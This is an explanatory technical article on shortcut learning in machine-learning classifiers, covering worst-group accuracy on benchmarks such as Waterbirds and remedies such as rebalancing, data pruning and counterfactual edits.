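# Reducing shortcut learning through the data, the model and inference

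## What is a shortcut, and how is a model's reliance on one measured?

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a machine-learning model relies on a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not reliably where people use the model. The core feature is the evidence the model should use instead. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows well on grass but fail on a beach. Here the grass is the shortcut and the animal is the core feature. The link between grass and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation, which means it holds only in some data.

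*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's overall rate of pneumonia.

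Ordinary testing does not reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, because the test set is usually a random portion of the same data, where the shortcut also works. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape. A difference between the training data and the data a model is later given is called a distribution shift, and reliance on a shortcut can be detected only under such a shift.

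The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world from those that arise from the way people collect data. For example, ducks do spend more time near water than sparrows, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of ducks is an accident of collection. Whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on the task, since the background would be the core feature for sorting birds by habitat.

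### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The standard example in this field is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model has to decide whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set 95% of each kind stand on the matching background. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, give the resulting counts:

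| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Each cell is a group of all the examples that share one label and one value of the shortcut. The 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land are the minority groups, where the background predicts the wrong label.

A rule that ignores the bird and reads only the background gets 4,555 of these 4,795 images right, or 95.0%. A model that fails on every waterbird on land and on nothing else scores 98.8%. Average accuracy therefore tells us very little about the 56. The usual remedy is to report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

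$$\text{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\;P\big(f(x)=y\mid \text{group } g\big)$$

Sagawa and colleagues measured both figures for a ResNet-50, a common image network, after ordinary training. The technical name for ordinary training is empirical risk minimization (ERM), because it looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss ℓ over the n training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

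The network classified every training image correctly, including the 56. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. When training stopped after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. So the baseline that a new method has to beat depends a good deal on how long the ordinary model is trained.

Two papers can report different average accuracies for the same model if they weight the groups differently. In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, with 642 waterbirds on each background. Sagawa and colleagues reweight the groups to their training proportions before averaging. Waterbirds on land then make up 1.2% of the total, so a 40% error rate on them lowers the average by less than half a point, compared with about 4.5 points without the weights.

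Worst-group accuracy is also noisy because it is computed from one small group. At 60% accuracy on 642 images, the standard error is about 2 points. Hill and colleagues also note that Waterbirds is known to contain wrong labels, which they left uncorrected to match the standard version.

Three other benchmarks are often used. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is hair colour, the shortcut is gender, and the smallest group is blond men (1,387 of 162,770 training images). MultiNLI contains sentence pairs, which the model classifies by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is negation words such as "never", which are correlated with contradiction; only 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs combine a negation with entailment. CivilComments contains online comments that the model classifies as toxic or non-toxic, and the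 shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity such as a religion.

After ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues found an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA, compared with 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI. The worst-group figure for CelebA is the least certain of these because the test set has only 180 blond men, which gives a standard error of nearly 4 points. The shortcuts also differ in strength. Mentioning an identity in CivilComments is a much weaker cue than the background in Waterbirds, since by Hill and colleagues' counts 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others.

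### Why ordinary training uses the shortcut

The simplest reason is that the shortcut helps. Suppose that the two labels, +1 and −1, are equally common. A core feature c points to the right label 80% of the time and a shortcut s does so 95% of the time, and their errors are independent once the label is fixed. Each cue takes the value +1 or −1. By Bayes' rule the evidence from independent cues adds up on the scale of log-odds:

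$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid c,s)}{P(y=-1\mid c,s)}=c\,\log\frac{0.80}{0.20}+s\,\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 1.39\,c+2.94\,s$$

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves, for any number of such cues, that logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum of this kind, arrives at exactly these weights given enough data. (A cue recorded on a larger scale gets a proportionally smaller weight, so its contribution to the sum stays the same.) When the cues disagree, the model follows the shortcut, because the shortcut's weight of 2.94 is larger than the core feature's 1.39. The model is then right 95% of the time in training, where the core feature alone would give 80%, so the average training loss shows no problem. But if the correlation changes and the shortcut becomes uninformative, the model's accuracy drops to 50%. If the shortcut instead points the wrong way 95% of the time, accuracy drops to 5%. A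 model that used only the core feature would have stayed at 80% in both cases.

This account does not cover Waterbirds, where the bird fully determines the label, so the background adds no information and a model could drive its loss to zero without using it. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute the reliance on shortcuts to the kind of solution that gradient descent finds. The margin of an example is the model's output multiplied by the true label, so it is positive when the model is right and grows with the model's confidence. Many linear classifiers can separate the same training data, but gradient descent on the logistic loss tends toward the max-margin one, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights.

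In one simulation, each of 1,000 training examples has 300 features. One feature equals the label. Another, the shortcut, agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large, so it needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same margin. The other 298 are random noise. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on about 100 examples, and the model fits those using the noise features. This works because noise weights tuned to those examples raise their margins in proportion to the number of noise features, while the disturbance to all the other examples grows only with the square root of that number.

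The trained model had 100% accuracy on the training data but scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and on about 30% of those where it did not. Sagawa and colleagues saw the same pattern in Waterbirds, with perfect training accuracy but poor test accuracy on the minority groups.

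Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the shortcut is large enough, the minority is less than a tenth of the data, and there are enough noise features relative to the size of the minority. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that with only two features, a perfect core feature and a two-valued shortcut, the max-margin solution ignores the shortcut, however strong the correlation. They argue that the max-margin solution uses the shortcut on real data because larger datasets are harder to separate. Fitting all the images through the core feature takes large weights, but fitting only the minority that way takes much smaller ones, and the shortcut can handle the rest.

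They also found a second mechanism, which works even in the two-feature case. At the start of training, all examples have about the same loss, so the first steps increase the shortcut's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. Later steps would undo this, but the gradients shrink as the loss falls, and the shortcut's share of the output decays only like 1/ln t, where t is the training time. To isolate the effect, they took a dataset with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting images and duplicated the aligned ones until they outnumbered the conflicting ones 10 to 1. Duplicating images doesn't change the max-margin solution, but networks trained on the larger dataset relied more on the shortcut.

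Margins are probably not the whole story for another reason. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks trained with squared error on data that fall into clusters, with the big clusters sharing the shortcut. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the weight on the direction of cluster k has the size

$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{v+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

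where π is the cluster's share of the data, μ its centre and v the average variance within clusters. With no variance the share cancels out and a rare cluster counts as much as a common one. With variance it does not. For centres at distance 1 and v = 0.5, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.49 and a cluster with 2.5% gets 0.05. Lim and colleagues show that the preference can persist when training penalises large margins, so a loss that controls margins may not remove the shortcut by itself.

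A model's reliance on a cue also depends on how easily it can extract that cue. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, or how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. On synthetic data, they found that networks could rely on a more available cue over a more predictive one. Deeper networks did this more, while linear models showed little of this bias. In images, they varied the number of pixels each cue covered, and a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object even when it was less predictive. Backgrounds may therefore be more available cues in animal photographs, since they usually cover more of the image than the animal does.

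### Measuring reliance directly

Worst-group accuracy is an indirect measure of reliance. A model can do badly on a small group because the shortcut misleads it, but also because the group has few examples to learn from or many wrong labels. Hermann and colleagues use a more direct score. They build data in which both cues are known, pass a grid of 900 test points through the model, and compare its decisions with two simple rules, one that uses only the shortcut and one that uses only the core feature. Reliance is the agreement with the first rule minus the agreement with the second. Some reliance is correct when the shortcut carries real information, as in the example with the 80% and 95% cues, so they subtract the reliance of the best possible classifier:

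$$\text{shortcut bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{model}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

The best possible classifier is rarely available for photographs or text. For such data, one can instead change only the shortcut and measure how much the model's output changes. Alavi ranks suspected shortcuts this way. In the two-cue example, flipping the shortcut changes the output by 5.9, while flipping the core feature changes it by 2.8. The measurement is less accurate if the edit changes more than the shortcut. For example, a new background that also damages the bird's outline would make the measured reliance too high.

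### Four kinds of shift

How much a shortcut costs depends on what changes between training and use.

The correlation may disappear, as it does in the Waterbirds test set, where the background no longer carries information about the bird. *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on robustness to such changes, gives the example of chest X-rays, where the label can correlate with the patient's age or the text font on the image in one dataset but not in the next.

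The correlation between the shortcut and the label may reverse, as in the simulation by Puli and colleagues. A model that depends on the shortcut can then do worse than guessing.

Both are changes in the mix of groups. In the notation of *Mind the GAP* the test distribution is a weighted sum of the same groups,

$$p_{\text{test}}=\sum_g \beta_g\,p_g$$

with weights β that nobody knows at training time. Accuracy on the new mix is the same weighted sum of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the worst of them. This is the main argument for worst-group accuracy as a yardstick: it gives a floor for every possible mix, including a complete reversal. The floor holds only as long as the groups cover the shortcut in question and the examples inside each group stay the same.

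Steinmann and colleagues warn that removing a known shortcut can lead a model to exploit another one, and datasets often contain several shortcuts. For example, a Waterbirds model might stop using the background but start using a photographer's signature. Comparing results across groups defined by bird and background would not necessarily reveal this.

Finally, the inputs themselves may change, for example because of a new camera or a bird species that was absent from the training set. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to one colour channel of every image in a small-image dataset and made the line brighter at test time, much like a camera fault. The line was unrelated to the label, but a ResNet still lost at least 27% in accuracy. *Change is Hard* (Yang and colleagues, 2023) covers a related case, in which an attribute is missing from the training data but present at test time, and treats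 it as a separate type of shift from spurious correlation. A method's success against one of these shifts is weak evidence that it will work against the other.

### Three places to intervene

Steinmann and colleagues sort remedies for shortcut learning by the stage at which they act. At the dataset level, people clean, edit or add examples to weaken the spurious correlation before training starts. At the model level, the correlation stays in the data, but a change to the loss, the architecture or the internal representation keeps the model from using it. At inference time, when the model is already in use, the correction acts on its input or internal state, for instance through a different prompt for a language model. This last option requires no new training, but the correction may have to be repeated every time the model runs.

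At every level, some information has to come from outside the training distribution. Alavi notes that two causal accounts of the world can produce identical training data but differ on which feature is stable. The Waterbirds images and labels alone don't establish that the bird, rather than the forest, is the stable feature. This information can come from group labels, edits that people know preserve the label, or an assumption, such as that shortcuts are easier to learn than core features, which is sometimes false.

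The survey places sample reweighting at the model level because it changes how much each example counts in the loss without changing the dataset. Resampling changes how often each example is drawn. Weighting a waterbird on land ten times as heavily in the loss produces the same objective in expectation as drawing it ten times as often, as Hill and colleagues note for class balancing. Both methods, together called rebalancing, aim for the same target distribution, in which the label and the shortcut are less correlated.

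## How does rebalancing a dataset weaken a shortcut?

There are three common ways to rebalance a dataset: subsampling, oversampling and loss weighting.

Subsampling discards images until the groups are the same size. Once, before training starts, it draws 56 images at random from each of the three larger Waterbirds groups and keeps all 56 waterbirds on land, leaving 224 images to train on. Oversampling keeps all 4,795 images but changes how often each is drawn. For each place in a training batch, the program picks one of the four groups at random and then an image from that group, so a given waterbird on land is drawn about 62 times as often as a given landbird on land. Loss weighting doesn't change how images are drawn, but multiplies each image's loss by a factor that depends on its group.

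### Deriving the weights

The factor comes from importance weighting, a standard method for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. If the data come from p and the target distribution is q, each sample gets the weight q/p. Applied to the training loss, the identity that Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, start from becomes

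$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\frac{q(x,y,s)}{p(x,y,s)}\,\ell(x,y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]$$

where x is the input, y the label and s the shortcut. The target should differ from the training data only in the link between y and s. It therefore keeps the images within each group as they are, and it keeps the overall share of each label and of each shortcut value, but it makes the two independent:

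$$q(x,y,s)=p(x\mid y,s)\,p(y)\,p(s)$$

Since p(x, y, s) = p(x | y, s) p(y, s), the first factor cancels and the weight is

$$w(y,s)=\frac{p(y)\,p(s)}{p(y,s)}$$

In Waterbirds, 1,113 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds, 3,554 have a land background, and 56 have both. The weight of a waterbird on land is therefore

$$\frac{(1113/4795)\,(3554/4795)}{56/4795}\approx 14.7$$

With these weights, 74% of the landbirds and 74% of the waterbirds are on land, so the background doesn't help predict the type of bird. In the earlier example, where the core feature is right 80% of the time and the shortcut 95%, the examples where the shortcut is wrong get a weight of 10 and the rest get 0.53. The shortcut's term in the log-odds then drops from 2.94 to zero, which leaves only the core feature's term.

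Rebalancing can instead give every group the same total weight. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) do this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* by weighting each example by one over its group's share of the data. When the weights are scaled to average 1, a waterbird on land gets a weight of 21.4. A third option is to balance only the classes, which requires no knowledge of the shortcut.

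| | Images | Label and shortcut independent | Equal groups | Equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.18 | 6.51 | 0.65 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.73 | 21.41 | 2.15 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 1.13 | 2.15 |
| Accuracy of a rule that reads only the background | | 62.9% | 50.0% | 95.0% |

The last row shows that balancing the classes does not change the correlation. Within each class, 95% of the birds still stand on the matching background. The 62.9% in the first column of weights is lower than the 76.8% that always answering "landbird" would score on the same weighted data, so it is not a remaining advantage.

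Making the groups equal in size also breaks the link, but it raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 50%. If the share is still 23% where the model is used, a model trained this way overestimates the log-odds of "waterbird" by about 1.2. This doesn't hurt worst-group accuracy, which doesn't depend on how common the groups are, but it matters to anyone who uses the model's probabilities.

Large weights also make training noisier, because a few images count for a lot. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 4,795 images, it is about 1,190 with the independence weights and about 650 with the weights that equalize the groups.

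### How much simple balancing gains

Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared subsampling and oversampling, of classes and of groups, with ordinary training and with more elaborate methods. One of these was group DRO, which keeps raising the loss weight of whichever group the model is currently doing worst on. For each method and dataset they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each one five times. These are the worst-group accuracies in per cent:

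| | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Classes, subsampled | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Classes, oversampled | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Groups, subsampled | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Groups, oversampled | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Balancing the groups improved results on every dataset, by 1 to 11 points, and performed about as well as group DRO on all but MultiNLI. Subsampling groups was also faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO.

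The gains look small because ordinary training does much better here than in the previous section, probably mainly because of tuning. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point of every method, including ordinary training, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, averaged over the datasets, with the smallest fall for group subsampling. So a good part of the gain credited to a balancing method can come from the group labels in the validation set, which were used even for methods described as needing no group labels.

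### Why weights wear off and subsampling doesn't

Loss weighting, oversampling and subsampling can all aim for the same target distribution, but in large networks they behave differently.

Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with class weights that ranged from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. The same happened when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, and when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Removing images from one class, however, had a lasting effect on the predictions. Their experiments weighted classes and involved no shortcut, but the explanation also applies to groups.

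That explanation goes back to margins. When an example's margin m is large, its logistic loss is close to e⁻ᵐ, and a weight w changes this to

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

Weighting an example by w is like subtracting ln w from its margin. For a waterbird on land, w is 14.7, so the model has to make up a difference of about 2.7. This matters a good deal while typical margins are around 3. But if the model can separate the training data, gradient descent keeps increasing the margins without limit, and 2.7 becomes negligible. A linear model ends up at the same max-margin solution with or without the weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this for deep networks.

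Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues measured how a model's size affects its reliance on shortcuts. They trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, weighting the groups equally. The narrowest network made mistakes on the training data and had a worst-group test accuracy of 74.4%. The widest networks fitted the training data perfectly, but their worst-group accuracy fell below 40%, even though their average accuracy was better. On Waterbirds, they trained logistic regression on random combinations of image features. Worst-group accuracy fell from 73.4% with 90 combinations to at most 57.6% in models large enough to fit all the training data.

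They explain this with the argument from the previous section, that when the majority is large, a model can fit the data with smaller weights by using the shortcut. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorize only the minority examples, whereas one that uses a noisy core feature has to memorize a fixed fraction of the whole dataset. Reweighting the loss doesn't change this comparison, but removing majority examples does. Their theorem covers only datasets with at most one minority example in 2,001, though their simulations show the effect at one in ten.

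Subsampling worked as this account predicts. On CelebA, a large network trained on a group-balanced subset with 3.4% of the data reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group and 88.9% on average. The best network trained on all the data with weighted examples had about the same average accuracy but scored 10 points lower on the worst group.

Penalizing large parameters and stopping training early can help keep the weights effective. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the weights' influence, whereas dropout (randomly switching off units during training) did not. Stopping early partly turns oversampling into subsampling, because the network never sees some of the majority examples. On Waterbirds, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' best oversampled model stopped after three passes. If a pass is 4,795 draws, the network had by then seen each waterbird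 on land about 64 times but had missed some 36% of the landbirds on land. When the team ruled out early stopping and strong penalties, performance fell by an average of 12 points with oversampling and 1.5 points with subsampling.

### When balancing the classes makes things worse

Class balancing is attractive because class labels are always available. However, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that each of the usual class-balancing methods can fail. They fine-tuned pretrained networks to near-zero training loss on three of the benchmarks, leaving out MultiNLI because its classes are already balanced.

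On Waterbirds, subsampling the classes lowered worst-group accuracy compared with no balancing. Landbirds are the larger class, so subsampling cuts them from 3,682 to 1,113. Landbirds on water fall from 184 to about 56, and from 3.8% of the data to 2.5%. On CelebA, subsampling improved worst-group accuracy. The only small group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so subsampling keeps all 1,387 of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that subsampling classes is risky when the larger class contains a small minority group. This agrees with the drop on Waterbirds in the table above, but it doesn't obviously explain the 51.2% on CivilComments, where both groups of non-toxic comments are large.

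Oversampling and loss weighting failed on CelebA and CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy rose early in training and then collapsed until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfit the minority group within the smaller class because training repeats those few examples so often. They propose removing part of the larger class, for instance until it is twice the size of the smaller one, and then oversampling the smaller class to close the remaining gap. This mixture reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 79.9% for oversampling alone. On CelebA, plain subsampling remained the best at 74.1%.

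They also found that larger pretrained networks generally had better worst-group accuracy when the classes were suitably balanced, even among networks that fitted the training data perfectly. In the 2020 result, increasing size lowered worst-group accuracy in small networks trained with group weights and in models built on random features, but it does not seem to do so in general.

### Equal groups are not always the best ratio

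Making all groups the same size is convenient, but it may not maximize worst-group accuracy. Groups differ in difficulty and in how many wrong labels they contain, so the worst group may need more than an equal share of the data. Hill and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Qiao and colleagues that, when only the final layer is retrained, equal groups often come close to the highest worst-group accuracy but may not reach it.

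Equal groups do worse than group DRO most clearly on MultiNLI, where they reach 69.6% at best, compared with 78.0%. Negation words occur in only 7% of the training pairs. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too strong for such a mild shortcut, because the loss of data cancels the gain. With six equal groups, half of the pairs a model sees contain a negation, and an entailment pair with negation has a weight of 22.6. Making negation independent of the label requires a weight of only 3.2 for such a pair. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues did not test this milder weighting, so it is unknown whether it would close the gap.

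### Unknown shortcuts and data pruning

Group weights require someone to know the shortcut and label it in every training example. Several methods estimate the groups instead. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a model briefly, treats its mistakes as the examples where the shortcut fails, and trains again with those examples repeated. In the comparison by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, it averaged 74.1% over the four benchmarks, compared with 76.2% for simply oversampling the classes.

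Recent work has looked for better signals to guide rebalancing. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags suspect examples by how a fully trained model responds to perturbations, and then rebalances. In a single run on one dataset, Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, even though the method flagged about twice as many images as the minority groups contain. The false alarms do little harm here because the model already classifies the extra majority images correctly. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) weights each training example individually, without using groups, by how well it matches a reference distribution. Images whose background lies between land and water keep a fairly high weight even when they belong to a majority group. The method still needs group labels for validation.

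Data pruning removes selected examples without reweighting the rest. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) showed that a few examples can cause most of a model's reliance on a shortcut. They drew a line through 100 training images, 2% of one class in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. At test time they drew the same line on every image of another class. The line caused almost no mistakes when the 100 training images were easy for the network to learn, but when they were the hardest ones, the network assigned nearly all of those test images to the wrong class. A plausible reason is that the network relies on the line only where the core feature is hard to use.

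They then trained a gender classifier on CelebA photographs in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, while removing the easiest 97% had no effect. A weak shortcut hardly changes how hard an image is, so one can prune the hardest images of each class without labels for the glasses.

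Pruning the hardest images backfires when the shortcut is strong. In Waterbirds, the hardest images are mostly from the minority groups, because the background makes the others easy to classify, so pruning the hardest images would strengthen the correlation between background and label. For this dataset, Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels and pruned only within the groups where the shortcut matches the label. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.9%, compared with 74.8% for ordinary training.

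Pruning methods designed to save computation ignore this problem. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025), in *DROP*, report that existing ones can produce highly biased classifiers. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained networks on different 10% subsets of four image datasets. In coloured MNIST, one of the four, the shortcut is the colour of handwritten digits and matches the label 99.5% of the time. Worst-group accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs, were:

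| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, classes balanced | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Random 10% | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Easiest 10% | 39.9 | 0.0 | 53.5 | 35.6 |
| Hardest 10% | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| Random 10%, balanced with group labels | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| Fazla and Hashemi's 10% | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

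Keeping the hardest examples works well on Waterbirds but very badly on MetaShift and UrbanCars, so a single difficulty score is not a reliable way to choose which examples to keep. Fazla and Hashemi compute two scores, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature. They first train a network to concentrate on whatever is already easy for it, which should be the shortcut. They then freeze that network and train a second one on what the first leaves unexplained, which should be the core feature. An example's average loss in the first network measures how hard its shortcut is, and its average loss in the second measures how hard its core feature is. They fill the subset first with examples that have a high shortcut loss, then with others chosen by their core loss.

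Their method used no group labels and matched or beat the subsets built with them, apart from a small deficit on Waterbirds. The lead on coloured MNIST is uncertain because the group-balanced result there varied by nearly 14 points between runs. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. The method also assumes that the network learns the shortcut before the core feature. This assumption fails when the shortcut is weak, as in Mulchandani and Kim's experiments.

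### Empty groups and many shortcuts

If a group has no training examples, p(y, s) is zero and the weight is undefined. LaBonte and colleagues say their findings would probably not apply to such data. The training data for Mulchandani and Kim's gender classifier included no women with glasses, and pruning could help only because it removed examples from the other side of the correlation.

Reweighting also helps little when a group is nearly empty. With 5 waterbirds on land instead of 56, each would get a weight of about 157, and the model could memorize all five without learning what waterbirds look like.

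Groups also become small quickly when there are several shortcuts. CivilComments marks eight kinds of identity, which researchers usually merge into one. If they were kept separate and combined with the two labels, they would form 512 groups. Ten two-valued shortcuts in Waterbirds would form 2,048 groups of about two images each.

### When balancing leaves or creates a dependence

The weights make the label independent of the shortcut s, but the best predictor may still use the shortcut. The best predictor ignores it in the simplest case, where the core feature depends only on the label and the visible cue depends only on s. In the balanced data, the probability of the label given both the core feature and the visible cue then equals its probability given the core feature alone. Waterbirds is close to this case because each image is a bird pasted onto a background.

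*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, however, gives a causal diagram for the bird example in which the bird's characteristics determine both its label and its surroundings. If photographs from nature follow this diagram, waterbirds photographed on land would tend to be particular species, such as gulls. Giving these photographs more weight would mostly give more weight to those species, so species and background would stay linked within the label. A second shortcut would also stay linked to the label, because the weights depend only on y and s. For example, a photographer's signature that predicts the label within each group predicts it just as well after reweighting.

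Balancing can also create a dependence between the shortcut and the feature the model should use. Suppose a diagnosis depends on both a lesion and the patient's age. Half of all patients have the lesion, half are old, and the two are unrelated. The chance of the diagnosis is 10% with neither the lesion nor old age, 50% with one of them and 90% with both. To make a model ignore age, someone could weight the patients so that age and diagnosis are independent, using weights of 1.67 for young patients with the diagnosis and old patients without it, and 0.71 for the others. In the weighted data, 60% of the young patients have the lesion but only 40% of the old ones. Among patients with the lesion, the chance of the diagnosis is 70% for the young and 79% for the old. Age alone no longer predicts the diagnosis, but it still helps predict it when the lesion is known, so a model given both will go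 on using age.

In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024), Jessica Schrouff and colleagues analysed failures of this kind. They found that balancing often produces a different distribution from the one you would get by deleting only the unwanted link in the causal graph, and that it can interfere with other remedies such as regularization. They advise working out the causal graph before balancing.

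### Does full balancing remove useful signal?

Roy Schwartz and Gabriel Stanovsky argued in a 2022 opinion paper that balancing language datasets will not eliminate shortcuts. If only single words are balanced, models go on to exploit subtler correlations. Even when "good" is equally common in positive and negative film reviews, "not good" still predicts a negative one. But balancing a dataset in every respect would remove information that people want a model to learn, including common sense and world knowledge. For example, knowing that ducks are usually near water helps a model recognize one in a blurred photograph. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend richer context, models that can decline to answer, and less reliance on large-scale fine-tuning.

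One reply is that rebalancing in practice targets only one named shortcut. This addresses the worry about lost knowledge better than it addresses the first half of the argument, because the other shortcuts remain.

The value of a correlation also depends on where the model will be used. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in regression models, reducing reliance on the spurious feature trades off against reducing test loss, so some reliance can improve performance on data like the training data. In the two-cue example, balancing lowers accuracy by 15 points if the shortcut stays 95% reliable, and raises it only if the shortcut's reliability drops below the core feature's 80%. That drop may never happen if a model is used only in the hospital its data came from, but it happened with the pneumonia classifier in the previous section as soon as it was given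 scans from new hospitals.

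## Can edited or generated examples break a shortcut?

Rebalancing can only reuse the examples a dataset already contains, so it helps little when hardly any waterbirds appear on land. A counterfactual edit creates the missing examples by copying an existing one and changing the shortcut but not the correct label. For instance, a waterbird can be cut out of a lake photograph and pasted onto a forest. Pasting every waterbird in the Waterbirds training set onto land gives a model 1,113 different waterbirds on land, whereas reweighting repeats the same 56.

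If every image gets a random new background regardless of the bird, the background no longer predicts the label. Rebalancing is meant to do this too, but random backgrounds also break links between species and background within each label. For example, gulls would no longer appear on land more often than other waterbirds do.

The simplest way to use an edited copy x′ is to train on it with the original label y. Some methods also penalize the model when its predictions for the original and the copy differ:

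$$\ell\big(f(x'),y\big)+\mu\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart the two sets of predicted probabilities are, and μ sets the strength of the penalty.

### Masking and background swaps

Masking covers the shortcut with a neutral fill. It is simple, but the mask can become a shortcut itself. If someone blanks out the hospital's metal token on X-rays, and most of the scans with a token show pneumonia, the blank patch predicts pneumonia as well as the token did. *SilverLining*, a preprocessing method for medical images, avoids this by applying the same pattern of changes to the images of every class. On chest X-rays from other institutions, it raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.77. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

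Masking can also work without anyone naming the shortcut. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) search for the parts of an image that a model depends on. Their program builds a mask one region at a time, choosing the region whose removal most shifts the prediction from the right class, such as goose, towards a similar one, such as coot. It then fills the mask with blurred or averaged colours and trains the model on the result under the original label. With CLIP, a model that matches images to text, they report gains of 5.7% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 18.0% on its variant ImageNet-R. However, the search can also mask a core feature, such as a swan's neck. The method is meant to stop a model from depending on too few cues of any kind, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from removing shortcuts.

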